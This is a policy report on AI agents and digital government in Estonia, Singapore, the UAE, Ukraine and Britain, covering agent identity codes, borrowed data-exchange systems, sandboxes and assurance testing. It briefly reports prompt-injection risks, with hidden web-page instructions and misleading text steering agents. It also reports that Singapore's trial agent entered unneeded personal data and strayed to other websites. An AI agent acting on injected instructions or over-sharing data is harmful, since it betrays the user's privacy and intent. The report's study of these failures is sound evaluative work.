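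Singapore has no general solution to offer residents in the meantime. Two days after the debate, its authorities warned people not to give personal agents the broad access and trust they might give a human assistant, according to CNA's *Singapore authorities warn of privacy, security risks from personal AI agents* (2026). Limited access matters even for an agent with a verified identity, because hidden instructions, perhaps on a web page, can make it do something its user never wanted. The trial with Google had highlighted such attacks. A registered agent is as vulnerable to them as an unregistered one, but it will do less damage if it may read only one income record.

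Estonia has moved faster towards a law, but its plan has narrowed. The June proposal covered people, companies and organisations, according to the Estonian government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). In August Ilves described a design in which each person would get a second code, probably beginning with 9, to which they could attach any number of agents and permissions. By October the draft law allowed only individuals to register, with one agent each, so companies will have to wait. Liina Vahtras, the economy minister, said the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, but would not give agents identities of their own. A month earlier, Vahtras (2026), in *Before we power businesses with AI agents*, had argued for registration with companies in mind.

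The ministry allowed 12 days for consultation on the draft, and Деловые ведомости reported criticism from practitioners, state agencies and lawyers. Cybernetica, which helped design Estonia's digital state, sent 11 pages of objections and called the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous. *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reports that no ministry had approved the draft by the deadline. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the cabinet nevertheless approved a bill on 12 November that would amend the Public Information Act. The bill's stated purpose is to separate a person's own actions from those of an agent and to tie the agent to a particular person, but critics quoted by Деловые ведомости called it a publicity stunt.

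Cybernetica's main technical objection is persuasive. Arne Ansper, its development manager, said that registering an agent does not make it secure, and that an agent also needs a way to log in and sign that is as strong as the ID card. Otherwise, an agent with broad powers could become the weakest way into the state's systems. Cybernetica has a commercial interest in this argument because Smart-ID uses its technology, but Singapore's experience in 2024 supports the objection. Companies there had used NRIC numbers as passwords, and a service that accepted an agent code as proof of identity would repeat their mistake, because the code is also only a number.

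If it were backed by strong keys, the code would establish who is accountable, because each code leads to a named person. It would also show that a machine was acting, though not necessarily which one if the parent replaced her agent without registering the change. The mandate would remain the hardest part, because every agency has to decide which permissions to offer and then enforce them. Aruait is doing this work for one complete service.

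Abu Dhabi has avoided much of the problem by running the agent itself. AutoGov works inside TAMM, so the government knows which software is acting and what the resident has allowed. Responsibility should also be easier to assign, since Abu Dhabi supplies the agent and runs many of the services it uses. The federal government could do the same with Mira. But residents have to use the government's agent, even when they are challenging a government decision.

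## What happened when larger countries borrowed these systems?

Larger countries have borrowed Estonia's data exchange software with some success, but they have found it harder to reproduce the registers, laws and public acceptance that make it useful. Finland adopted the software, and Ukraine built its own version with Estonian help and EU money. Britain cited Estonia when it proposed a digital identity in September 2025, then dropped the plan within ten months. Nearly all of this record concerns digital government, not AI. There appears to be no documented case of a larger country adopting an AI system that Estonia, Singapore or the UAE built for its own public services.

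### Copying, adapting and taking inspiration

*Learning from abroad* (Dolowitz and Marsh, 2000) defines policy transfer to include ideas as well as policies and institutions. The term covers both a ministry that installs foreign software and a minister who comes home from a visit with an idea, so it helps to distinguish degrees of borrowing. A country can copy a system outright, adapt it by keeping the main idea and changing the details, or take inspiration from it and build something quite different.

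Dolowitz and Marsh also explain why transfers fail. In an uninformed transfer, the borrower doesn't know enough about how the original works. For instance, a government might build a central database because it mistook X-Road for one. An incomplete transfer leaves out something that made the original succeed, such as the personal number behind Estonia's ID card. An inappropriate transfer ignores differences between the two countries, perhaps by making an ID card compulsory where people have long opposed one.

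| Borrower | What moved | What did not | Kind of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | X-Road's code, and later joint responsibility for it | Estonia's identity card and laws, because Finland had its own | Copying |
| Ukraine | X-Road's design, Estonian specialists and EU standards | Estonia's reliance on a card and a web browser | Adaptation |
| Britain | The example of a state digital identity | The common personal number, the linked registers and public acceptance | Inspiration |
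| India | Nothing from a small state | Not applicable | None |

### Finland runs the same software

Finland's data exchange layer, part of the Suomi.fi group of public services, uses X-Road. Finland opened a development version in 2014 and put the system into production in late 2015, according to the European Commission. Finland and Estonia now develop the software together through NIIS, so Finland has a say in its future and does not depend on Estonia for updates.

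Finland was an unusually well-prepared borrower. Sirviö's *Estonia and Finland* traces the countries' digital cooperation back to the late 1990s. Finland issued its first digital ID card in December 1999, more than two years before Estonia did. It also already had a population register, so it needed X-Road mainly to connect systems it had built itself.

Even so, connecting the two countries took years. They planned to link their exchange layers in April 2017 and did so in February 2018 (Estonian Information System Authority, *Finland's and Estonia's data exchange layers connected to one another*, 2018). Their tax authorities began exchanging data over the link in 2021 (Suomi.fi, *Smoother services and more efficient cooperation between authorities*, 2022). According to X-Road's website, the population registers had long shared deaths, name changes and new addresses, but in batches and about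 once a year. Shared software made faster exchange technically possible, but each pair of agencies still had to agree on what to send.

Finland has connected more than 800 public digital services to its exchange layer, according to the Universal DPI Safeguards Framework's *Finland*. Adoption is broad, but the count does not show that Finnish agencies rely on X-Road as much as Estonian ones do, since a service that receives one query a month counts the same as one that receives thousands a day. Estonia started in 2001, when it had few online services, and built many later services around X-Road. By 2015, Finnish agencies probably had other ways to exchange data and less reason to replace them.

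Finland is itself fairly small, with about 5.6 million people. Brazil is a better test of size, and several of its states use X-Road. According to X-Road's *Implementation Models*, some of the people involved in Mato Grosso complained that the security checks make exchanges slower than direct connections, and questioned whether they should have to follow the standards. Mato Grosso and another state, Piauí, are still working to link their separate systems. The software can evidently run in a large federation, but each state has to decide for itself that common rules are worth the trouble.

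### Ukraine adapted the design

Ukraine has well over 20 times as many people as Estonia. Its data exchange layer, Trembita, follows X-Road's design, according to Diia's *System of Electronic Interaction of State Electronic Information Resources*, an official Ukrainian page. But Trembita runs Cybernetica's own commercial product rather than the open-source code that Finland uses.

Trembita launched in January 2020, about seven years after the first research on it. Burba and Rudenko (2025) report in *Trembita* that agencies made 80 million exchanges through it in 2020 and 5.3 billion in 2024, while the number of connected registers rose from 30 to 165. In early 2025, almost two-thirds of the data went to Diia, the state's app and web portal for public services.

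Ukraine departed most from the Estonian model with Diia, an app launched in 2020. Eesti Elu, an Estonian-Canadian newspaper, points out that Estonians mainly use a web browser to deal with the state, while Diia centres on the phone. Ukraine's acting digital minister says that 24 million people use the app. Ukraine's digital ministry has said that Estonia was the first country whose example it followed, and the ministry later agreed to help Estonia develop an app based on Diia.

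Ukraine also adopted some of the safeguards. The European Commission reports that a 2023 decree requires Trembita to record each time someone views a person's data, and that a newer module is meant to show people who viewed their data and why. Estonia's data tracker does a similar job.

Estimates of the time Trembita saves are much less reliable than the figures for its growth. Burba and Rudenko work for the e-Governance Academy, the Estonian organisation that managed the project. They assume that every exchange saves six minutes, based on the trips and queues that an online service replaces, and multiply this by 13 billion exchanges. But many exchanges replace no trip, such as when the finance ministry's monitoring system checks a record. Their total of about 161,000 years also implies a year of 336 days. Cybernetica's figure of 285,500 years, for 23 billion exchanges, seems to come from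 the same formula.

### Would it have worked without aid and war?

Ukraine had years of outside help. The academy has worked there since 2012, and the EU paid for the main projects. The latest ran from November 2022 to December 2025 on a budget of €17.4 million, according to *European Union Supports Ukraine's Digital Path to the EU*, published by the EU's diplomatic service. That is only roughly 50 cents per resident, though it excludes earlier EU projects and Ukraine's own spending.

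The specialists may have mattered more than the money. The academy says it contributed 340 of the connections that let one system draw data from another. Ukraine had 945 active connections in May 2025, so the academy's share would be more than a third if all 340 were still running. A larger country could buy the same software, but it might struggle to find outside experts who would stay for a decade.

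Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 reduced Trembita's active connections from 193 to 131 in six months, but the number had passed its old level by the end of the year. Brookings' *Digital resilience in a time of war* (2024) credits the war with speeding up several changes, including the move to cloud storage and European acceptance of Ukrainian digital credentials.

The war also created needs that a peacetime government does not have. Families who have fled their homes cannot easily visit the offices that hold their records, and people now claim compensation for destroyed housing online. Two systems for conscripts and reservists received 7.5% of Trembita's data in early 2025. This growth shows that the design can handle heavy traffic in a large country, but some of the growth comes from obligations people did not choose.

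Trembita had passed its first billion exchanges before the invasion, so the war cannot fully explain its success. The war more likely explains why it later grew so quickly and why ministries were willing to cooperate. Another large country could probably build a similar system, but should not expect to match Ukraine's pace.

### Britain tried to do without a common number

Britain's best-known attempt at a digital identity, GOV.UK Verify, did not copy Estonia. It had no state card and no common personal number. Users chose a company, such as Barclays or the Post Office, which checked their documents and credit history and gave them a login. In *Investigation into Verify* (2019), Britain's National Audit Office compared the results with the plans:

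| Measure | Plan | Result by early 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 25 million by 2020 | 3.6 million |
| Government services connected | 46 by March 2018 | 19 |
| Sign-ups that succeeded at the first attempt | 90% | 48% |
| Estimated benefits over four years | £873 million | £217 million |

Even after people in Britain had verified their identity, each department still had to find them in its own records. A woman claiming a benefit, for example, might be listed under her maiden name or an old address. In Estonia, the department would look up her personal code. Britain has separate numbers for health, tax, social insurance and driving, so each department had to match people in its own way.

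The central team also had little power over the rest of government. At least 11 of the 19 services offered another way to log in. Between 2016 and 2019, only the tax authority paid its invoices for using Verify. The team had dropped support for people acting on someone else's behalf, so an accountant couldn't use Verify to file a client's taxes. AI agents would have met the same obstacle. Verify closed in 2023 with almost 10 million accounts, far more than in 2019 but well short of the target.

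### The 2025 plan and its opponents

In September 2025, Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced a national digital ID, which people would have needed to prove their right to work. Ministers cited Estonia, among other countries, as an example of how such a system could benefit the public. Estonians had come to know their card as a way to sign contracts and file taxes from home, but ministers introduced the British scheme mainly as a way to curb illegal migration.

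Nearly 3 million people signed a petition against the UK's digital ID plan, and critics warned of more surveillance, according to SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026). The projected cost was £1.8 billion over three years. In January 2026 the government said the ID would not be mandatory, according to Biometric Update's *UK to launch spending, delivery inquiry into national digital identity scheme*, and in March it began consulting on a voluntary version. The incoming prime minister, Andy Burnham, cancelled the scheme in July. His spokesperson said the time and resources would go to needs such as the cost of living, New Vision's *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026) reported.

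An earlier British identity card scheme issued fewer than 15,000 cards before a new government abolished it, promising to reverse "the erosion of civil liberties". Ministers in 2025 therefore had good reason to expect resistance to their plan. It looks like what Dolowitz and Marsh call an inappropriate transfer, although the government cancelled it before anyone could find out whether the technology would work.

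It would probably have been incomplete as well. The National Audit Office's *Managing digital identity* (September 2026) finds that much of the value of Estonia's ID comes from the data exchange, digital signatures and access records around it. A British ID on a phone would not have cleaned up old databases or linked one department's records to another's.

Britain still has a digital identity system of sorts. By January 2026, more than 13 million people had used GOV.UK One Login, the successor to Verify, to reach over 120 services. The health service has a separate, unconnected login with more than 45 million registered users. The government is also developing digital driving licences, and private companies offer certified identity checks. The arrangement is untidy, but people can see what each part is for. The National Audit Office concludes that, in countries without a history of compulsory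 identity systems, success depends on people finding a digital identity useful.

### India did not need a small state to go first

India's Aadhaar shows that a country can build a very large identity system without a smaller model to copy. Since 2010, the government has given more than 1.3 billion people a 12-digit number linked to their fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. The enrolled population is roughly a thousand times that of Estonia. A shop or office can check a person's fingerprint against a central database instead of relying on a card.

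High coverage did not guarantee that people received what they were owed. The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied subsidised food in the state of Jharkhand, where the government introduced fingerprint checks in randomly chosen areas before others. The checks alone did not measurably reduce theft from the programme. The value of food received fell by about 10% among the roughly one quarter of recipients who had not already linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card. When the state later used the new transaction records to decide how much grain to send to shops, theft fell considerably, but so did the amount genuine recipients got.

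The trial covered one poor state and an early version of the system, so its figures may not apply to India today. But it shows a risk that governments can easily miss if they measure success by coverage. A government can enrol almost everyone and still turn away people whose fingerprints the scanner cannot read, unless the shop has another way to serve them.

India also had to fix its design after the launch. The National Audit Office reports that, following data breaches, India let people generate temporary tokens to use in place of their Aadhaar number. Austria deals with the same problem by giving each sector of government a different token for the same person, so that officials cannot easily combine records. Both are alternatives to Estonia's single open code, and the Austrian version might be easier to accept in a large country where people have little trust in their government.

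### Can a country borrow an informal network?

Software and laws may be the wrong things to copy if something else produced them. In *Estonia's Digital Transformation*, Kattel and Mergel (2019) argue that Estonia did not follow a careful plan. They apply the economist Albert Hirschman's "hiding hand", the idea that people sometimes start ambitious projects only because they underestimate the difficulties, and then have to be inventive to finish them.

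In the early 1990s, Estonian policymakers pushed what Kattel and Mergel call "crazy ideas" without foreseeing most of the problems. People in overlapping government and business networks solved those problems as they came up. Success then gave the organisations involved a "mission mystique", a shared sense of purpose that the networks helped to sustain. This process produced the compulsory digital identity and the common infrastructure.

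The account fits Estonia well but is hard to use as advice, because a government cannot tell at the start whether its optimism will lead to invention or to a write-off. Verify's planners also underestimated the difficulties, and the National Audit Office listed optimism among the programme's failings. The networks may explain the different outcomes, since British departments that would not pay their invoices were unlikely to improvise together.

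The e-Governance Academy is more hopeful. It accepts that luck and timing explain much of Estonia's success, but says in *Why did Estonia succeed with its digital transformation* that the people who built the system have since extracted a blueprint for others. The academy earns part of its income by exporting that blueprint, so it has an interest in believing this.

Ukraine's experience partly supports the academy's view. Some members of Estonia's network moved there and worked with the same Ukrainian officials for years. Ukraine itself created a digital ministry, whose head was also a deputy prime minister. This suggests that a country can borrow experience by bringing in people who have it, provided that it has a capable organisation for them to join. Ukraine could not borrow the trust among Estonians who had known each other since the 1990s, so its officials had to develop their own.

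Networks can also lose momentum. The Resolution Foundation's *Estonia's radical transformation*, written partly to draw lessons for Britain, says "the steam seems to have run out" of Estonia's digital agenda. If so, a country that studies how Estonia works now may learn little about how Estonia built its system.

### Ukraine's AI came from Google

The clearest example of AI in these borrowed systems is Diia.AI, an assistant that can complete a few services inside a chat. It launched on Diia's web portal in September 2025 with one service, an income certificate (Kyrychenko, 2025, *New Diia.AI tool brings artificial intelligence help to Ukraine's e-government portal*). In May 2026 it reached the app, where people can request a residence certificate for themselves or a child. It also notifies drivers of new traffic fines, with a link to pay.

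Diia.AI runs on Google's Gemini, not on AI from a small state, and British and Swiss aid supported the app version, according to *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026) from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation. The ministry mentioned the assistants in Estonia and Singapore mainly to stress that only Ukraine's provided services in the chat, as UNN's *AI assistant launched on Diia portal in Ukraine* reported. Estonia's Bürokratt was still mostly answering questions at the time. Abu Dhabi launched AutoGov a month after Diia.AI, so Ukraine is unlikely to have copied that either.

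Estonia contributed indirectly. Diia.AI can issue an income certificate because Diia gets data from the state registers through Trembita. Ukraine had spent years on those connections before it added a language model.

Diia.AI gained a million users in about a week, according to RazomUA's *Million in a Week* (2026). The ministry later reported 3 million users in the app's first month, more than twice the population of Estonia (EconoTimes, *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month*, 2026). The ministry called the app version an open beta at launch, so it was officially still a test even though it had the reach of a national service. Some of those users may only have opened a message about a fine.

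The ministry says that a separate AI consultant in Diia's support service closes over 90% of enquiries, but an enquiry can be closed without being solved. RazomUA found that the ministry had published neither an error rate for Diia.AI nor a way to appeal against its mistakes. Errors may be rare and easy to correct when a certificate only repeats what a register contains. They would matter more if Ukraine let the assistant handle benefits or military deferrals, where a wrong answer could cost someone money or send them to the front.

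## What can a sandbox show about AI in government?

Ukraine opened Diia.AI to millions of people without publishing how often it made mistakes. A sandbox lets a government look for mistakes first, on a small scale and under supervision. The most informative example from the three small states is a trial that Singapore ran with Google in late 2025, in which AI agents worked through government websites and forms. The trial exposed faults that a ministry would want to know about before a launch, including the agents' tendency to enter personal data that a form did not need. It did not show whether residents would get better service, and Google helped report the results. There is even less evidence on sandboxes that relax the law for government AI, and the best studies of sandboxes that relax rules come from British finance.

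### Testing the software and testing the rules

Suppose a ministry wants an agent to refuse childcare subsidies to families who earn too much, but the law requires an official to sign every refusal. A technical sandbox with invented families can show whether the agent reads incomes correctly.

The ministry also needs to know what would happen to families if no official signed. Tests on invented families cannot show this, because invented families never appeal or fall behind on the rent. The ministry could find out only through a regulatory sandbox that waives the signature rule for real families.

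Singapore's trial with Google was a technical sandbox, while the UAE's RegLab and the sandboxes in the EU's AI Act are regulatory. Success in one kind is weak evidence of success in the other. In a technical sandbox, an agent could read every income correctly and still need a legal exception that parliament would never grant. In a regulatory sandbox, a trial without signatures could go smoothly for six months because no family with complicated finances happened to apply.

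### The AI Agents Sandbox

Google, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, GovTech and IMDA ran the four-month trial, called the AI Agents Sandbox, and published their findings in May 2026. They tested computer-use agents, which operate websites much as a person does. The software takes a screenshot, a model chooses where to click or what to type, and the software carries out that step and takes another screenshot. An agency can therefore try an agent on an old website without rebuilding it. The drawback is that the screenshots capture whatever is on the screen.

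The partners chose three uses with different levels of risk, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore. Fintech News Singapore gives more detail on what went wrong:

| Use | What worked | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Checking government websites | The agent measured response times, tested search boxes and found faults that the testers had planted | Misleading text on a page could trick it |
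| Safety-testing chatbots | It entered test prompts with close to full accuracy, in several languages and formats | The model's own content filters blocked some of the prompts |
| Applying for social assistance | It guided users through a whole application and asked about missing or inconsistent details | It entered data the form did not need and sometimes wandered off to other websites |

Planting faults is a sound way to test a checker because the testers know the right answers in advance. The planted faults included dead pages, filler text and web addresses from a test version of the site. A conventional script might miss a page that loads perfectly but contains only filler, so the agent's ability to interpret what it saw was useful. The agencies' summary does not give the number of false alarms, which a full assessment would include because engineers soon ignore a tool that keeps flagging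 healthy pages.

Testing a chatbot for safety involves asking it difficult questions and judging whether its answers are acceptable. The figure of close to full accuracy covers only entering the questions. Automating this step saves a lot of tedious work, particularly across several languages, but judging the answers is harder and matters more. The agencies described the approach as reliable at scale, though "not entirely error free".

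The social assistance trial is the most relevant to public services, and its result was the most worrying. The testers gave the agent some information that the application did not require, to see whether it would leave this out. In "a significant number of cases" the agent entered some of the extra information, and it only occasionally asked a person to confirm first. The agencies' summary gives no percentage, so this could have happened in a fifth of the applications or in most of them. A ministry would need the figure, because human checks might make an error in one application in a hundred tolerable, but an error in one in three would mean redesigning the agent.

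A parent applying for a childcare subsidy might give her agent a folder containing a payslip, a birth certificate and a letter about her depression. If the agent copies a line from the letter into a box for "other circumstances", an official learns something he had no need to know, and the parent cannot take it back. A service like Myinfo would reduce this risk by sending the form only the fields it asks for, but some risk would remain because many social assistance forms also have boxes where applicants explain their situation.

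The screenshots could also capture identity numbers or financial details that were on the screen for some other reason. This is difficult to fix because the agent has to look at a page before it can work out which parts to ignore.

The agencies recommended matching human oversight to the risk. A person should approve high-risk actions beforehand, while staff could review low-risk ones afterwards if the results are reversible and people can get mistakes corrected. In the parent's case, the agent might save a draft by itself but need her approval to submit it. If she reads the form before approving it, she might also notice the line about her depression.

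### What was missing from the trial?

The sandbox was a controlled environment, and many of the difficulties in public services arise outside one. The agencies' summary reports no decisions on real claims, no payments and no appeals. A complete and tidy application is a good sign, but a family needs the right amount of money on time. If the agent misunderstood how the family's income was calculated, the payment would be wrong even if the form looked perfect.

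People who need social assistance are also often harder to help than the applicants in a typical test case. They may have lost documents, share a phone with relatives or feel too ashamed to mention a debt. A social worker might notice a hesitation and ask another question, but an agent that relies on what people type would probably miss it. A trial on real applications, with a social worker checking each one, would show how often the agent misses such cues.

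The agencies suggested that such an agent reduces the need for helplines. To test this, they would have to compare applicants who used the agent with similar applicants who used a helpline, and measure mistakes, completion times and follow-up calls for both groups. The summary describes no such comparison, so the savings remain a reasonable guess.

Routine service also lasts longer than the four-month trial. Over time, websites change their layout, suppliers update their models and the staff who understood the trial move to other jobs. The trial ended around December 2025, and Google's agents have probably improved since then. Some of the failures and successes may therefore be out of date, and an agency that buys the current version would have to test it again.

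Starting in a sandbox was reasonable despite these gaps, because letting an untested agent file real claims for poor families would have been irresponsible. The agencies recommended controlled testing followed by gradual use in real services.

### Google's part in the results

Google was testing its own technology. Teo said in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Google Cloud's AI Asia Event* that agencies would get early access to Project Mariner, Google's computer-use tool. GovInsider reported that the government presented the sandbox alongside its adoption of Google's Gemini models on disconnected servers. Google therefore stood to gain if the trial made agents look useful and their risks manageable.

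The results also came out as part of the launch of a National AI Partnership between Google and the digital ministry, covering health, education and business. The launch was on 20 May 2026, the day the agencies published their summary. MDDI's *Google and Singapore Expand Partnership to Accelerate AI Impact* (2026) says the sandbox findings include the best practices agents need to work "safely and efficiently". Google's *Accelerating AI impact in Singapore* contains almost the same sentence. Neither announcement mentions that the agent had entered data it should have left out.

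On the same day, Singapore updated its voluntary guidance for organisations that use AI agents. MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) reports that the new version drew on feedback from more than 60 companies and added case studies involving Google and others. The agencies' summary of the sandbox also names a Google protocol as an example of the open standards that agents from different suppliers will need. The example may be good technical advice, but a reader cannot easily tell whether an independent team would have chosen it.

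The government had its own reasons to want a good result. It was buying Google's products, and it hopes to make Singapore a global centre for technology that makes AI trustworthy. So both partners had an interest in success, and there was no obvious third party to challenge them.

Even so, the partners did publish failures that a purely promotional report would probably have omitted, such as the agent sharing unnecessary data and straying to potentially malicious websites. Google's involvement more likely affected which questions the partners asked and which results they emphasised. For example, the partners could test whether Google's agent was able to complete an application, but a social service agency might first have asked whether a simpler form would remove the need for an agent.

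A good reply to these concerns is that the trial could hardly have happened without Google. Agencies cannot test a product before its release unless the supplier gives them access, and by the time it is on general sale, officials may already be using it. The supplier's engineers are also useful during testing. When the model's filters blocked the prompts for testing chatbots, somebody had to decide which controls to relax, and an outside team can rarely change such settings by itself.

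Singapore's government also learned by taking part. In a later speech, *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo*, Teo compared the sandbox to trying "our own dog food" and argued that the government would have little credibility in governing agents if it had not tried them itself. This is persuasive, since officials who have watched an agent misread a form are likely to write better rules than those who have only seen a sales demonstration.

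The reply is a reason for a supplier to provide access and engineers, but not for it to help choose the measures or write up the results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that third parties independently verify agents in realistic, changing conditions. A government could accept Google's help in setting up a trial, then pay a university to repeat the most important tests and give it the right to publish whatever it finds.

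To learn from a sandbox, an agency has to keep the evidence. *Singapore's agentic AI framework gives government a practical path forward* (2026), a post on an Australian blog about digital government, notes that contracts determine how much control agencies have over logs, testing and changes to the model. If only the supplier holds the log of what an agent did, the agency has to rely on the supplier's account of why an application went wrong. The post also warns of "impressive pilots and uneven outcomes" unless agencies define the public benefit they want and measure it.

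Agencies can do more of this checking themselves as tools improve. In October 2026, Singapore's government launched a starter kit for testing agents (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*).

### RegLab and temporary exceptions to the law

The UAE's Regulations Lab, or RegLab, opened in January 2019 and deals with projects that existing law does not fit. A law issued by Sheikh Khalifa, then president, had authorised the Cabinet to grant temporary licences for testing new technologies such as AI, according to The National's *Sheikh Khalifa issues law on legislation for future technologies*.

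The UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution No. (14) of 2019 Organizing the Issuance of Temporary Licenses* (2019) sets out the procedure. A project qualifies if it uses AI or another advanced technology and the country has no legislation designed for it. An application then goes through four stages:

1. The applicant submits evidence that the project is feasible, a study of its effects, a plan for managing its risks and proof of relevant expertise.
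2. RegLab assesses the project and collects the views of the government bodies concerned.
3. If it supports the project, it sends the Cabinet a recommendation that lists the federal laws from which the project needs an exception.
4. If the Cabinet agrees, RegLab issues a licence and decides how long it lasts.

The licence holder must obey every law except those the licence expressly names. For example, a company might want to deliver medicines by autonomous drone. The UAE might have no law on such deliveries, but existing rules could require a pilot for every aircraft and a pharmacist to hand over certain drugs. A licence could waive the pilot rule and leave the pharmacist rule in force.

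The company would also bear all liability to third parties, during the licence and after it ends, which gives it a strong reason to be careful. But an injured person would have to claim from the company even if the government's decision to lift a rule partly caused the damage. The government can demand financial guarantees, which matter because a small company might not have enough money to pay.

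RegLab is meant to produce laws as well as trials. Under the Cabinet resolution, it must use the projects to prepare legislation, and *Emerging technology regulation request*, from its partner the Dubai Future Foundation, invites companies to "co-create" that legislation. The foundation argues that regulating too early may stifle an innovation, while waiting too long may fail to prevent harm. Working with companies can help because they know how their technology behaves, but they also know which rules would keep out their competitors, so someone without a product to sell should take part too.

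Outsiders would have trouble learning from the results. The resolution requires RegLab to keep records of applications but does not require it to publish findings or explain why the Cabinet refused a licence. It also puts RegLab inside the Cabinet's secretariat, so the government that wants the UAE to be a testbed also supervises the tests. Dubai Future Foundation's *UAE Regulations Lab* lists support for the country's role as a testbed among RegLab's purposes and advertises it to multinationals and startups.

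RegLab does not appear to have published an evaluation of any AI system in a public service. It mainly serves companies, so the federal plan to move half of government to AI agents could go ahead without it. Ministers who want to change a rule for their own AI agents can ask the Cabinet directly.

### What does the AI Act require of Estonia?

Estonia has less freedom to design its own arrangement, because the EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox at national level. *Article 57* of the Act originally set a deadline of 2 August 2026 and let countries meet the requirement by sharing a sandbox or joining an existing one. Sharing would suit Estonia, because its auditors found that it has few AI specialists.

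The deadline is now 2 August 2027, according to the law firm CMS. The European Union changed it in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It also allows the AI Office, which supervises the most general AI models for the European Commission, to set up a sandbox for the whole EU.

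Estonia does not appear to have opened a sandbox of this kind by early December 2026. Its Aruait project will include a test, but it is not a sandbox under the Act.

RegLab can lift a rule, but the AI Act's sandboxes mainly offer supervision and advice. A participant agrees a plan with the regulator, which helps it work out how the law applies. The participant remains liable for any damage it causes, but avoids fines under the Act if it follows the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith.

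That might be enough to help in Estonia, where the auditors thought uncertainty about the rules held agencies back. The Act also lets sandbox participants, under strict conditions, reuse personal data collected for another purpose to develop certain systems in the public interest, including ones that improve public services. This could greatly help a hospital or benefits agency that has the right records but no legal basis for training a model on them.

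However, Estonian agencies may have little time to use the sandbox. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include software that decides who qualifies for a public benefit, now start on 2 December 2027. If Estonia opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, an agency will have four months, the length of Singapore's entire trial, to get advice and act on it before then.

Other countries may also learn less from a sandbox than they hope. A participant receives a report when it leaves the sandbox, but the report becomes public only if the participant and the regulator both agree. A company whose system did badly is unlikely to agree. The published reports could therefore cover mostly successful trials, even if the regulators have seen many failures.

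Rules are stricter for testing a high-risk system on real people outside a sandbox. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that the tester must register the trial, obtain participants' consent and plan for withdrawals. These conditions protect people but may change the results. People who agree to let an AI agent handle their benefit claim are probably more comfortable with technology than those who refuse, so the agent may look easier to use than it is.

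### What more funding does and does not prove

The best evidence on the effects of regulatory sandboxes comes from financial companies in Britain, where the Financial Conduct Authority created the first one. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) found that companies raised 15% more capital after they entered the sandbox. Their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%, so if 20 out of 100 similar companies would otherwise have found investors in a given period, about 30 would after entering. The companies were also more likely to survive and obtained more patents.

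Companies entered the sandbox at different times, so the researchers could check whether a company's funding rose when it entered, compared with companies that had not yet entered. A simple comparison of companies inside and outside the sandbox would have been misleading, because the regulator picks the participants, and a company that impresses a regulator may impress investors anyway. Comparing companies by entry date is also much stronger than a before-and-after comparison, although a company might still apply just when it is ready to grow and would have attracted money regardless.

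VoxEU's *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding* explains why investors might respond to a company's admission to a sandbox. A company with a new financial product knows far more about it than an investor does, and neither can be sure how the regulator will treat it. Admission reassures investors on both points. There may be wider benefits too, since *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found positive effects beyond the participating companies.

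Funding was a fair thing to measure, since *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), an earlier version of the study by Cornelli and colleagues, names access to capital as a key objective of such sandboxes. But investors look for companies that will make money, and a company can make money from a product that is bad for its customers. For example, a lender in the sandbox may attract investors with an app that approves loans in seconds, while some borrowers take on debts they cannot repay. To find out whether the sandbox made products safer, researchers would have to compare complaints, losses and defaults among the customers of companies that took part and companies that did not.

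To show that a sandbox led to better rules, someone would have to identify which rules the regulator changed because of a trial, and check whether the new ones worked once every company had to follow them. A rule that works for ten closely supervised companies may fail when hundreds must follow it and some look for loopholes.

Selection also limits what the other sandboxes can show. RegLab admits only applicants who can show that their project is feasible and they have the expertise to run it. If nearly all its projects succeeded, that might be due more to the screening than to the licences. In Singapore, the partners selected the tasks as well as the technology, and two of the three tasks involved testing software, where a mistake would not cost a resident any money.

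Government agencies do not look for investors, so the British funding figures have no direct equivalent in public services. The closest equivalent is probably an agency's budget. An Estonian agency might find it easier to get money for AI from the finance ministry after completing a sandbox trial. That would help good projects that currently never start, but it would also help bad ones if the ministry treated a place in the sandbox as proof that the system worked.

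## Can AI assurance frameworks be carried from one country to another?

A country can adopt the text of another's AI assurance framework fairly easily, but it has to supply its own test data, local knowledge and legal duties. Of the three small states, Singapore has done the most to develop frameworks that others could borrow. It has linked its guidance to American and international standards, and organisations from eight other jurisdictions joined one of its testing projects. However, the guidance is voluntary, and no public evidence appears to show that it has made AI systems less harmful. Estonia's main duties will come from EU law, while the UAE relies largely on principles and labels.

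### Testing a hospital's AI, step by step

Changi General Hospital in Singapore has an AI application that summarises patients' medical reports and recommends follow-up checks. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how the technology company SoftServe tested it. The first three steps below follow that account. The foundation did not publish the hospital's thresholds or results, so the other four steps show how such a test would normally continue.

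1. Name the use. The application takes a patient's reports and the medical guidelines, and produces a list of key facts and a recommendation.
2. List the possible harms. The hospital worried most about wrong facts and wrong recommendations. A patient who should return in one year might hear that five is soon enough.
3. Choose the tests. SoftServe used old patient records for which a medical expert had set the right answers. It checked the final summary, then the facts the model had extracted, and then whether those facts led to the right recommendation under the guidelines.
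4. Set the thresholds before seeing any results. An average score can hide a serious error, so the hospital might require 98% of all facts to be correct and allow no mistakes in the number of polyps a colonoscopy found.
5. Record the results, including each failure, the test cases and the version of the model.
6. Decide. A named person releases the application, restricts it, sends it back for repair or rejects it.
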